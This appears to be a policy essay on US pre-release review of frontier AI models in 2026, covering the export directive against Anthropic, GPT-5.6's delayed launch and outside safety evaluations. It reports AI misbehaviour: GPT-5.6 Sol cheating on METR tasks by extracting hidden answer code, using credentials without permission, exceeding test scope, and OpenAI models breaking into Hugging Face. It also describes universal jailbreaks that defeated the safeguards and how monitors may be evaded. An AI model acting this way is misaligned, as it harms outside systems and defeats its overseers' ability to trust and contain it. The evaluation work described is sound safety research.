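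The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. More than 100 cybersecurity and technology policy experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, arguing that the jailbreak exposed only capabilities that other models already offered and that defenders needed the tools.

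Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Access came back in two stages, the first on the evening of 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Commerce dropped the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic said the change covered US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the list had more than 100 of them.

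The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. According to Fortune, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The public shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic also began working with the government and several technology companies on a common way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. Nobody had agreed on one before the directive.

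For those 18 days the United States did license an AI model in the ordinary sense of the word. Commerce required what it called a licence, then decided by letter which organisations no longer needed one. The White House official said in July that no permission was required, which was true of GPT-5.6, but Fable 5 had needed a licence a month earlier.

### What power Commerce had over GPT-5.6

The directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters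 to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on all foreigners. Commerce did not specify in the letter which military-intelligence use it meant. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

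A larger doubt raised in the essay is whether using a model counts as receiving an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay on the developer's servers. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But in 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

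Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States do not cover ordinary software in the form that computers run, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the original code. If running such software is not an export despite that possibility, using a model should not be one just because the model could be distilled.

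Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the authority plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. A model's answer could therefore count as technology if it helped someone build such a tool. However, this argument covers only dangerous answers, and most answers are harmless. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the two. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

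A bill in Congress also gives some reason to doubt that the law goes this far. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein says the House thought this necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied to software used remotely.

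Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter. OpenAI also serves its models worldwide from its own computers, and it would presumably have had similar trouble sorting users by nationality at short notice. Most of the same legal objections would have applied. However, the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation, and Anthropic may have been able to argue that this covered Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived. OpenAI could not have made that argument because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale.

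Commerce would have had a stronger legal case if it had restricted only the weights, which are the clearest case of controlled technology. Such a letter would not have stopped customers from using GPT-5.6, but it could have barred OpenAI's foreign researchers from working on it. Either way, export law would not have given Commerce any power over OpenAI's American customers. OpenAI could in principle have checked customers' nationality and launched only in the United States, but it would have had to build the checks first and give up its foreign market.

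A company with a good legal case could still have lost a great deal while waiting for a court to rule. A legal software company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the Anthropic directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the last of the controls a week later. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's label has been much slower. A federal judge wrote in March that nothing in the statute supported the label, but the dispute was still in the courts in June, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly within two weeks of the preview, so even a quick lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the delay it accepted.

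### Whether OpenAI could have refused

Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have broken the law by launching on 26 June, so it seems to have had no legal duty to wait. It could still have faced a credible threat, meaning that the government had the power to act against it and seemed willing to. Commerce had a power that was legally doubtful but took effect within hours, so whether the review was a licence in all but name depends on whether officials would have used that power against OpenAI.

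Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that officials might have compelled OpenAI to comply if it had refused. Officials asked both companies to restrict a model voluntarily, and when Anthropic said no, it received a directive the same day. A directive had not always been the likely result of refusing. When the White House intervened over access to Mythos earlier in the year, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* judged that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. After 12 June, every developer knew that refusing could also mean losing its product.

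Lutnick's part in the GPT-5.6 talks made their connection to the directive against Anthropic obvious. He had signed that directive only 12 days before he reportedly warned OpenAI not to go ahead without more agencies' agreement. No published account says he threatened OpenAI with export controls, but Altman would have known that Lutnick could impose them.

However, OpenAI's work with the administration on the release reportedly began before the directive, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why the cooperation started. Axios' source also denied that the administration was "suddenly taking a heavier hand". But the early contact does not show that OpenAI had agreed to limit the release. On the day of the preview, Altman called the limit "bad news" and wrote that it came "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI had therefore been briefing the government while still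 planning to release the model to everyone.

The government may also have been less ready to punish OpenAI than Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI also had better connections. Its president, Greg Brockman, is the largest single donor to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, and five days after the directive Altman sat next to Trump at a summit in France. These good relations gave officials less reason to single OpenAI out, but they also meant OpenAI had more goodwill to lose by refusing a request.

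Fable 5 also posed a different problem, because it was already on sale and officials believed they had seen someone defeat its safeguards. If OpenAI had gone ahead on 26 June, officials would have faced a new model with no known jailbreak, made by a company that had kept them informed for weeks. They might only have protested, at least until someone found a way round its safeguards.

OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This is weak evidence, because a company that needs the government's goodwill would probably say that even if it had felt compelled. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, takes the opposite view. It calls the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and considers it certain that OpenAI took note of them. That is a reasonable inference,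 but OpenAI has never confirmed it. The company had other reasons to agree, including a chance to influence the permanent procedure and the prospect of a wide release within weeks.

Most likely, OpenAI was free to refuse but had good reason to think that refusing could hurt it more than waiting. Ball goes further, saying that every leading developer now needs "an explicit green light from the government". The evidence for such a general rule is thin, because it comes from only two companies, one that refused and one that agreed. The White House is right that the law did not require permission, but its claim that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" does not fit what happened. Officials removed names from OpenAI's list of partners and asked it to delay a planned launch.

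### What the August framework changed

By early July the government seemed to want clearer rules. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, cites a Financial Times report that officials were working with the leading developers on "voluntary standards" for cybersecurity. A developer that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. Such standards would have resolved much of Ball's complaint, as long as developers could read them.

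The June order called for a framework by 1 August. The White House finished it on time but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On the morning of the 4 August briefing, Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be true if the draft was incomplete or had changed since.

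Outsiders know the contents of the August framework only through people who attended the White House meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account. The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A covered frontier model must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the document does not clearly define either term. This test seems broader than the June order's, which concerned only hacking ability.

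During the government's 30 days of access, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models", but doesn't make clear whose. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, takes this to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, a company that submits a model will have to restrict its own use of it during the review, including for research. That would be a real burden on the developer, but it would also address the risk of a company using a powerful model internally for months before selling it, which many earlier proposals overlooked.

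| Part of the complaint | GPT-5.6 in June | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A comparison with Mythos | Closed, state of the art and a national security risk, with the last two undefined |
| Who decides | Two White House offices made the request, and Commerce wanted more agencies to agree | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
| Time limit | None published | Up to 30 days of government access |
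| Choice of trusted partners | OpenAI proposed a list and the White House removed some names | Unclear |
| Appeal | None known | None reported |

The time limit is the clearest improvement, though it comes from the June order and covers only the period before trusted partners get the model. The criteria are now in writing, but a developer still cannot be sure whether they cover its model. There is also no reported way to challenge a decision. The White House could argue that a voluntary scheme does not need an appeal because a company can leave, but that would be more convincing if the government had promised not to use export controls against a company that stayed out. No such promise has been reported.

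The government has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). He objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what the government looks for. Those reasons apply less clearly to the definition of a covered model or the method for picking trusted partners.

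Smaller developers left out of the 4 August briefing have the most practical complaint. They have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read, and they worry that a few large companies are helping to write rules that will shape the whole market. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the briefing. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies did too, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room.

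Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are divided over being excluded from the review. They avoid its cost and delay, which may help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The review also excludes open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which worry the US government a good deal.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined, and that companies that stay out can face informal pressure. If that happens here, the framework could work like a licence without any further threat from Commerce. Customers, insurers and investors might start asking whether a model had been through the review.

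### Proposals to put review into law

Ball, Rozenshtein, Anthropic and the Center for American Progress disagree on many points, but all four want Congress to set the rules. Several proposals were circulating by August.

- **The Great American AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ball says it is very close to his own plan, in which private auditors would check how developers manage risk and the government would supervise the auditors. He calls the draft imperfect but a large step forward.
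- **The FRONTIER Act**, a bipartisan bill that Trahan also sponsors, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Under the June order, by contrast, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** is another recent bill. The Center for American Progress describes it and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts at the problem. The centre itself wants Congress to let the President restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided that the government discloses its reasons and the company can go to court.
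- **The Remote Access Security Act** would do nothing to set criteria for a release. By extending export controls to remote use, it would remove one of the main legal doubts about the directive against Anthropic and so make a future threat stronger.

None of these bills was law in August. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, while the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had only just been introduced. Several senators had written to the administration to ask about the framework, and the Center for American Progress wanted hearings after the summer recess. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

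A statute could provide the criteria, deadlines and appeals that OpenAI lacked, but it would be less able to keep politics out. At the end of June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ben Rossen's point that this would include the leaders of any new commission with power to license models or halt their release. Ball agrees with the ruling and considers it another argument for private auditors. He would have elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical bodies outside the government judge whether a particular model met that standard.

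## What the review tested and whether it made the release safer

OpenAI fixed weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before the public release on 9 July, but there is little public evidence that the government's review led to those fixes. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tested the model, has published no results. Most of what outsiders know about the model's risks comes from OpenAI and organisations that OpenAI invited to test it.

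### The case that the review was too weak

The government's stated concern in June was hacking. A review limited to hacking could miss a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, or that tended to act against its users' wishes. Because the government did not publish the results, outsiders could not check its conclusions. The process was also formally voluntary, so OpenAI could in principle have read CAISI's findings and launched the model unchanged.

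METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, raised similar doubts about its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said this had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also argued that pre-release tests cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. CAISI would have had the same problem unless OpenAI gave it that access, and neither has reported that it did.

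METR still called the exercise "an excellent step forward", and thought it useful to work out how outside testing should run before formal oversight adds friction. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, describes such testing as "a necessary step" in preventing misuse. On this view, early access is useful even without legal powers, because testers can report weaknesses while the developer still has time to fix them, and the developer usually wants to. This argument is convincing for weaknesses that are easy to fix, but less so when a fix would delay a launch or block many legitimate customers.

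### What is known about CAISI's tests

Axios reported that "additional testing" preceded the 7 July approval. If all of it happened during the limited preview, it lasted at most 11 days. The Next Web wrote of "weeks of government testing", but Axios, its source for the details, gave no duration.

CAISI's usual methods are better documented. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a 5 May notice from NIST, which houses CAISI, said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST said the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI advises developers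 rather than imposing conditions. The tests of GPT-5.6 probably followed this pattern, but neither side has confirmed it.

The public does not know which version of GPT-5.6 CAISI had, whether it tested anything besides hacking, what standard the model had to meet, what CAISI found, or whether it asked for any changes. OpenAI's safety reports of 26 June and 9 July do not mention CAISI, although they summarise the work of several other outside testers. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credited "expert organizations", which might include CAISI, and its trusted partners with helping to strengthen the safeguards during the preview.

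CAISI publishes some of its work. In May it released NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), and in July it assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's publications list also includes a December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1, conducted with its American counterpart before the model's full deployment. Full details of GPT-5.6's hacking ability might help attackers, but CAISI could still release a summary.

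AISI also tested GPT-5.6, at OpenAI's invitation. It has published separate posts on GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra but none on GPT-5.6, so its main findings are public only in OpenAI's summary.

### Why OpenAI rated Sol below "Critical"

That summary is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the public release. In it, OpenAI rates its models under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which abilities could lead to severe harm and what safeguards they need.

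OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "High" if the model removes a bottleneck that stops attackers from working at scale, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It rates the ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna "High", the first time it had given that rating to the smaller models in a family.

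OpenAI tested for Critical ability by having Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, in campaigns lasting several days. Sol found bugs and turned some of them into components of an attack. It also got further than GPT-5.5 with one flaw, which GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI thinks it had plenty of leads and was held back mainly by poor judgement about which to pursue.

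This is reasonable evidence that Sol fell short of Critical, but a negative result depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Sol succeeded 24.9% of the time with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. An attacker with more time, or better tools around the model, might get further than OpenAI did.

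| Test | Tester | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in exploiting known flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | OpenAI | 47.9% | 73.5% |
| Working attacks from known flaws within two hours (ExploitGym) | OpenAI | 15.1% | 24.9% |
| Demonstrating flaws in browser components from limited hints (SEC-Bench Pro) | OpenAI | 45.8% | 71.2% |
| Expert-level security puzzles | AISI | 85% | 95% |
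| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | AISI | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

The results depend a good deal on the task. Sol made large gains on OpenAI's three benchmarks, which give the model a known flaw or hints about where to look. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, used current products with no known flaw to start from, and judged Sol equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol discovered serious new flaws, including one in a widely used database system, but neither it nor GPT-5.5 solved any of the hardest challenges.

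AISI's network simulation is more worrying. From it, AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least a small company network with weak defences if someone directed it to and it already had access, but cautioned that the simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. Even so, OpenAI's definition of Critical mostly concerns well-defended targets, so a model can fall below that threshold and still be dangerous to organisations that neglect their security.

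Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the June version of OpenAI's safety report, thought Sol was substantially better than GPT-5.5 but not as good as Mythos. He also complained that OpenAI leaves out much that Anthropic includes in similar documents.

### How well the safeguards worked

A High rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards, and one of these is training the models to refuse prohibited requests. While Sol or Terra writes an answer, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause the output for a further check. For all three models, a fast filter picks out conversations about hacking or dangerous biology and passes them to a second AI model, which blocks answers that break the rules. OpenAI also reviews accounts with suspicious patterns of use and limits the most sensitive abilities to users it has vetted.

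On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the filter and the second model together caught 80.6% of high-risk hacking content and missed about one item in five. OpenAI responds that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the misses were independent, an attacker would get five such exchanges in a row past them only about once in 3,600 tries. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests.

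OpenAI therefore concentrated on finding universal jailbreaks. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against its own system, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak from this search initially let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI made changes, the same jailbreak let an attacker complete none of them.

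AISI then found other universal jailbreaks that broke the hacking safeguards in every round of testing, often after only a few hours' work. Some allowed long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block each one before the launch, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. AISI's testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and a live view of what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI's automated search didn't have this information, which may be why it missed what AISI found.

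Much the same happened with GPT-5.5, for which AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. There is likewise no published test showing that the version of GPT-5.6 that went on sale withstood AISI's attempts to break it.

These findings make the government's treatment of GPT-5.6 seem inconsistent with the withdrawal of Fable 5, which followed a single reported jailbreak. In July the administration supported a wide launch of GPT-5.6, although an allied government's testers had repeatedly broken its safeguards and expected to do so again. OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, though, and the government had also let Fable 5 return after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. Officials may have decided that no model could be completely resistant to jailbreaks,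 as Anthropic had argued, but they have not said how much resistance they now require.

The biology results partly support the complaint that the review was too narrow. SecureBio found that Sol correctly refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models on the same test. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol's refusals were slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5's, but it also blocked fewer harmless requests. The gap in SecureBio's results may exaggerate the danger, because the best models had additional filters, and OpenAI says SecureBio tested Sol with its biology filters switched off. Those filters caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content in OpenAI's tests. A government reviewer would still want to examine SecureBio's result, and it is not clear that CAISI did.

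### What changed between 26 June and 9 July

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report issued at the start of the limited preview, provides a baseline for identifying some of what was new by July. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period" in June and for general availability in July. In July it also added the results of AISI's tests and an account of work by four private security organisations. It announced tighter account security for some users with access to the most sensitive hacking abilities, and steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions". The access restrictions match the administration's concern about foreign users, though OpenAI has not linked the two.

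Other evidence of improvement is weaker than it looks. The June report already included the 700,000 GPU-hours and the jailbreak that OpenAI reduced to zero, so that work came before the preview. In July OpenAI wrote that Sol's safeguards blocked "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models, but that figure doesn't compare them with the safeguards of 26 June. The share of high-risk hacking content that the monitor caught fell from 81.6% to 80.6%. That change is probably too small to mean much, but OpenAI published no other direct before-and-after comparison of the hacking safeguards.

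The private testers' work is the best evidence that the extra time helped. They got access on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so their testing continued into the preview. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the public launch. If it had released the model openly from the start, as it originally planned, the public would have had it while the testers were still working, and some fixes would probably have come after release. The government can take some credit because it asked for the delay, even if CAISI's own tests contributed nothing.

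OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. The roughly 20 partners could help with that, but they were a poor test of misuse because OpenAI had chosen organisations it trusted. Altman's remark about "many changes" after talks with officials is the most direct public evidence that the review affected the product, but OpenAI has not published a list of the changes.

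### Why METR's estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270

METR tested for a different risk, that Sol could do long technical tasks without supervision and perhaps automate AI research. To measure a model's "50% time horizon", testers give it software tasks of varying difficulty, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 11 hours therefore refers to the person's working time, not the model's. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* misses this distinction when it reports how long Sol "worked".

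Sol cheated too often for METR to get a reliable figure. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
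|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The remaining data could rule out so little that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

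METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

Because Sol cheated fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR said it might worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

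### The Hugging Face break-in

On 11 July, two days after the public release, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had done it.

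SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes much of the activity to the unreleased model, which it describes as an internal research model. OpenAI had weakened both models' refusals to measure their full ability. The version of Sol involved therefore differed from the one customers had been using since 9 July, so the incident does not show that the public product's safeguards failed.

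A review of GPT-5.6's public release could not have directly prevented this. The review would not have covered the unreleased model, and OpenAI could have run the same test with Sol whether or not the public had access. Filters and account checks are meant to stop customers from misusing a model, but in this case OpenAI itself had deliberately weakened the model's refusals and then failed to keep it isolated from the internet.

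A broader review might have helped, because there had been warnings. AISI reported that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. When given one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. OpenAI's monitoring found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do seriously unwanted things during coding work, such as using login credentials without the user's permission, though such cases were still rare. OpenAI published these findings on 9 July. They gave a reviewer good reason to ask how OpenAI contained its models during tests, although they did not point to a break-in at another company.

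The incident also weakens METR's reassurance about OpenAI's internal monitoring. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, cut off the intrusion, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part only eight days later. Monitoring that catches misbehaviour in everyday coding may be too slow for a model that is attacking real systems.

Outside testers face the same danger. OpenAI reported that models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times in an AISI evaluation that began on 25 July. Two cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, so it also needs secure facilities. Without them, a government review could create some of the risk it was meant to reduce.

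### What would settle the question

The public record supports a modest claim. GPT-5.6 was probably somewhat safer to release on 9 July than on 26 June, because outside testers had more time to find weaknesses and OpenAI had more time to fix them. It does not show how much safer, or whether CAISI found anything that the other testers had missed. OpenAI and the government could answer most of this by publishing a few facts:

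- **CAISI's findings and OpenAI's responses, with dates.** These would separate the effect of the government's tests from that of the private testing that began on 3 June.
- **The same attacks run against both versions of the safeguards.** If AISI or another outside tester needed hours to break the June version and weeks to break the July version, the delay clearly improved the product.
- **The vulnerabilities that partners fixed during the preview.** These would show whether the head start for defenders was useful. OpenAI has not reported how many flaws its partners found, how serious they were, or how many they had patched by 9 July.
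- **Confirmed cases of serious misuse since the release.** A low number would be encouraging, although it could also mean that OpenAI had failed to detect some, or that few attackers had tried.

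## How pre-release review changes the timing of new models

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later than planned, which shortened the model's time as the company's newest flagship by about a fifth. The full procedure in the June order could shorten a model's time as the flagship by more than half, though by much less if the government and the company ran their tests at the same time. Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to delay releases themselves, and several of these delays were longer than the one the government had requested.

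### What a few weeks are worth

OpenAI complained in June that waiting keeps the best model from people who need it. How much they lose depends on how much better the new model is than the one they have. Terra roughly matched GPT-5.5 at half the price, so a customer who would have switched to it on 26 June paid about double for the same work until 9 July. OpenAI says its November flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the previous one on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Waiting a month for a model like that would be expensive for a heavy user.

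Some people had already built GPT-5.6 into their work. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, had tested it before the launch. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that after losing access he "quickly started to go insane without it".

The opposing view is that a delay of a few weeks is worth accepting to guard against a serious attack, from which a hospital or a bank may not fully recover. Customers who wait still get the model eventually.

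Both views can be right about the same model, because a new flagship doesn't improve equally at everything. The launch page for September's flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of ability | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench, a test of professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
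| Exploiting software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

A delay would have made little difference to a customer who cared only about the first row. Someone automating office work would have lost a lot by waiting, as would an attacker if the safeguards failed. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a model has improved much more at hacking than at ordinary work.

Pre-release review also weakens American companies' position against their competitors, especially in China. Trump gave this as his reason for cancelling the May signing. Among American companies, the effect in June was small and uneven. Anthropic's Fable 5 came back at the end of the month, so for a little over a week Anthropic had its best public model on sale and OpenAI did not. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out, and Axios does not report that officials had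 asked either of them to wait. If the government reviewed every leading American developer in the same way, none of them would lose ground to the others, but foreign developers would still gain.

### OpenAI's releases before and after June

If review were slowing OpenAI down, its flagship models should have come out further apart after June. The table covers the main models from GPT-5.1 on, with the months for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 taken from 9to5Mac. Intervals before GPT-6 Astra are rounded.

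| Model | Wide release | Days since the previous one | Known government review or limited preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | About 95 | None known |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 30 | None known |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | About 85 | None known |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 50 | The UK's AISI tested its safeguards; no known US request to wait |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | About 75 | US government tests, and a 13-day limited preview at its request |
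| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | 56 | A few days with organisations in an OpenAI programme; no known US request to wait |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | None known |

The average interval between model releases rose from about 55 days for the three intervals between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 to nearly 70 days for the three since then. Most of that difference disappears if the earlier average includes the long gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which raises it to about 65 days.

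The table leaves out lesser releases such as GPT-5.3 Instant. It also leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out between the two Astra flagships, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). Counting these models would shorten the gaps on both sides of June.

With so few cases, one unusual release can change the result. Only GPT-5.6 had a wait that the US government is known to have requested, and without those 13 days it would still have come out about 62 days after GPT-5.5. The 75-day gap before GPT-6.2 Astra occurred because OpenAI itself decided not to release a model in between.

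OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks after GPT-5.6. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) nevertheless said that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals and of open models, which may be true when it is compared with the industry as a whole.

A delay like the one in June would not show up in the average interval between releases. If GPT-6 Astra would have come out on 3 September anyway, holding GPT-5.6 back for 13 days made the gap before it 13 days longer and the gap after it 13 days shorter, which left the average unchanged.

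### How much time as the newest model GPT-5.6 lost

Suppose a review delays an otherwise ready model by *d* days, and the next flagship comes out *T* days after this model's planned release date. The review shortens the model's time as the company's newest flagship from *T* days to *T* − *d* days, a reduction of *d*/*T*.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June but did so 13 days later (*d* = 13). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 69 days after the planned launch (*T* = 69). GPT-5.6 was therefore the newest model for 56 days instead of 69, a loss of about 19%. Most customers got GPT-6 Astra a few days after 3 September, so the true share lost is slightly smaller.

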